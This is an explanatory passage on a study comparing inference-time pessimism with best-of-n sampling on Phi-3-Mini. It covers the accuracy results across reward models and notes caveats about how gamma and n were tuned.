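Huang and colleagues compared their method, inference-time pessimism, with best-of-n using 8,192 samples. They tested the small language model Phi-3-Mini on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. With a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to the starting model, while inference-time pessimism raised it by 0.9%. Inference-time pessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons across three sets of questions and four reward models, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

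These comparisons used the best γ for inference-time pessimism but a fixed n for best-of-n, so they mainly measure how well pessimism protects against drawing too many samples, not whether it improves on a well-chosen n. For questions with only right and wrong answers, the group's own theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal.

Inference-time pessimism also needs a signal of true quality to set γ, because the best value depends on the reward model's error and on how well the reference policy covers good responses, and a developer knows neither in advance. But it simplifies tuning, because the developer can draw as many samples as the budget allows and adjust only γ.
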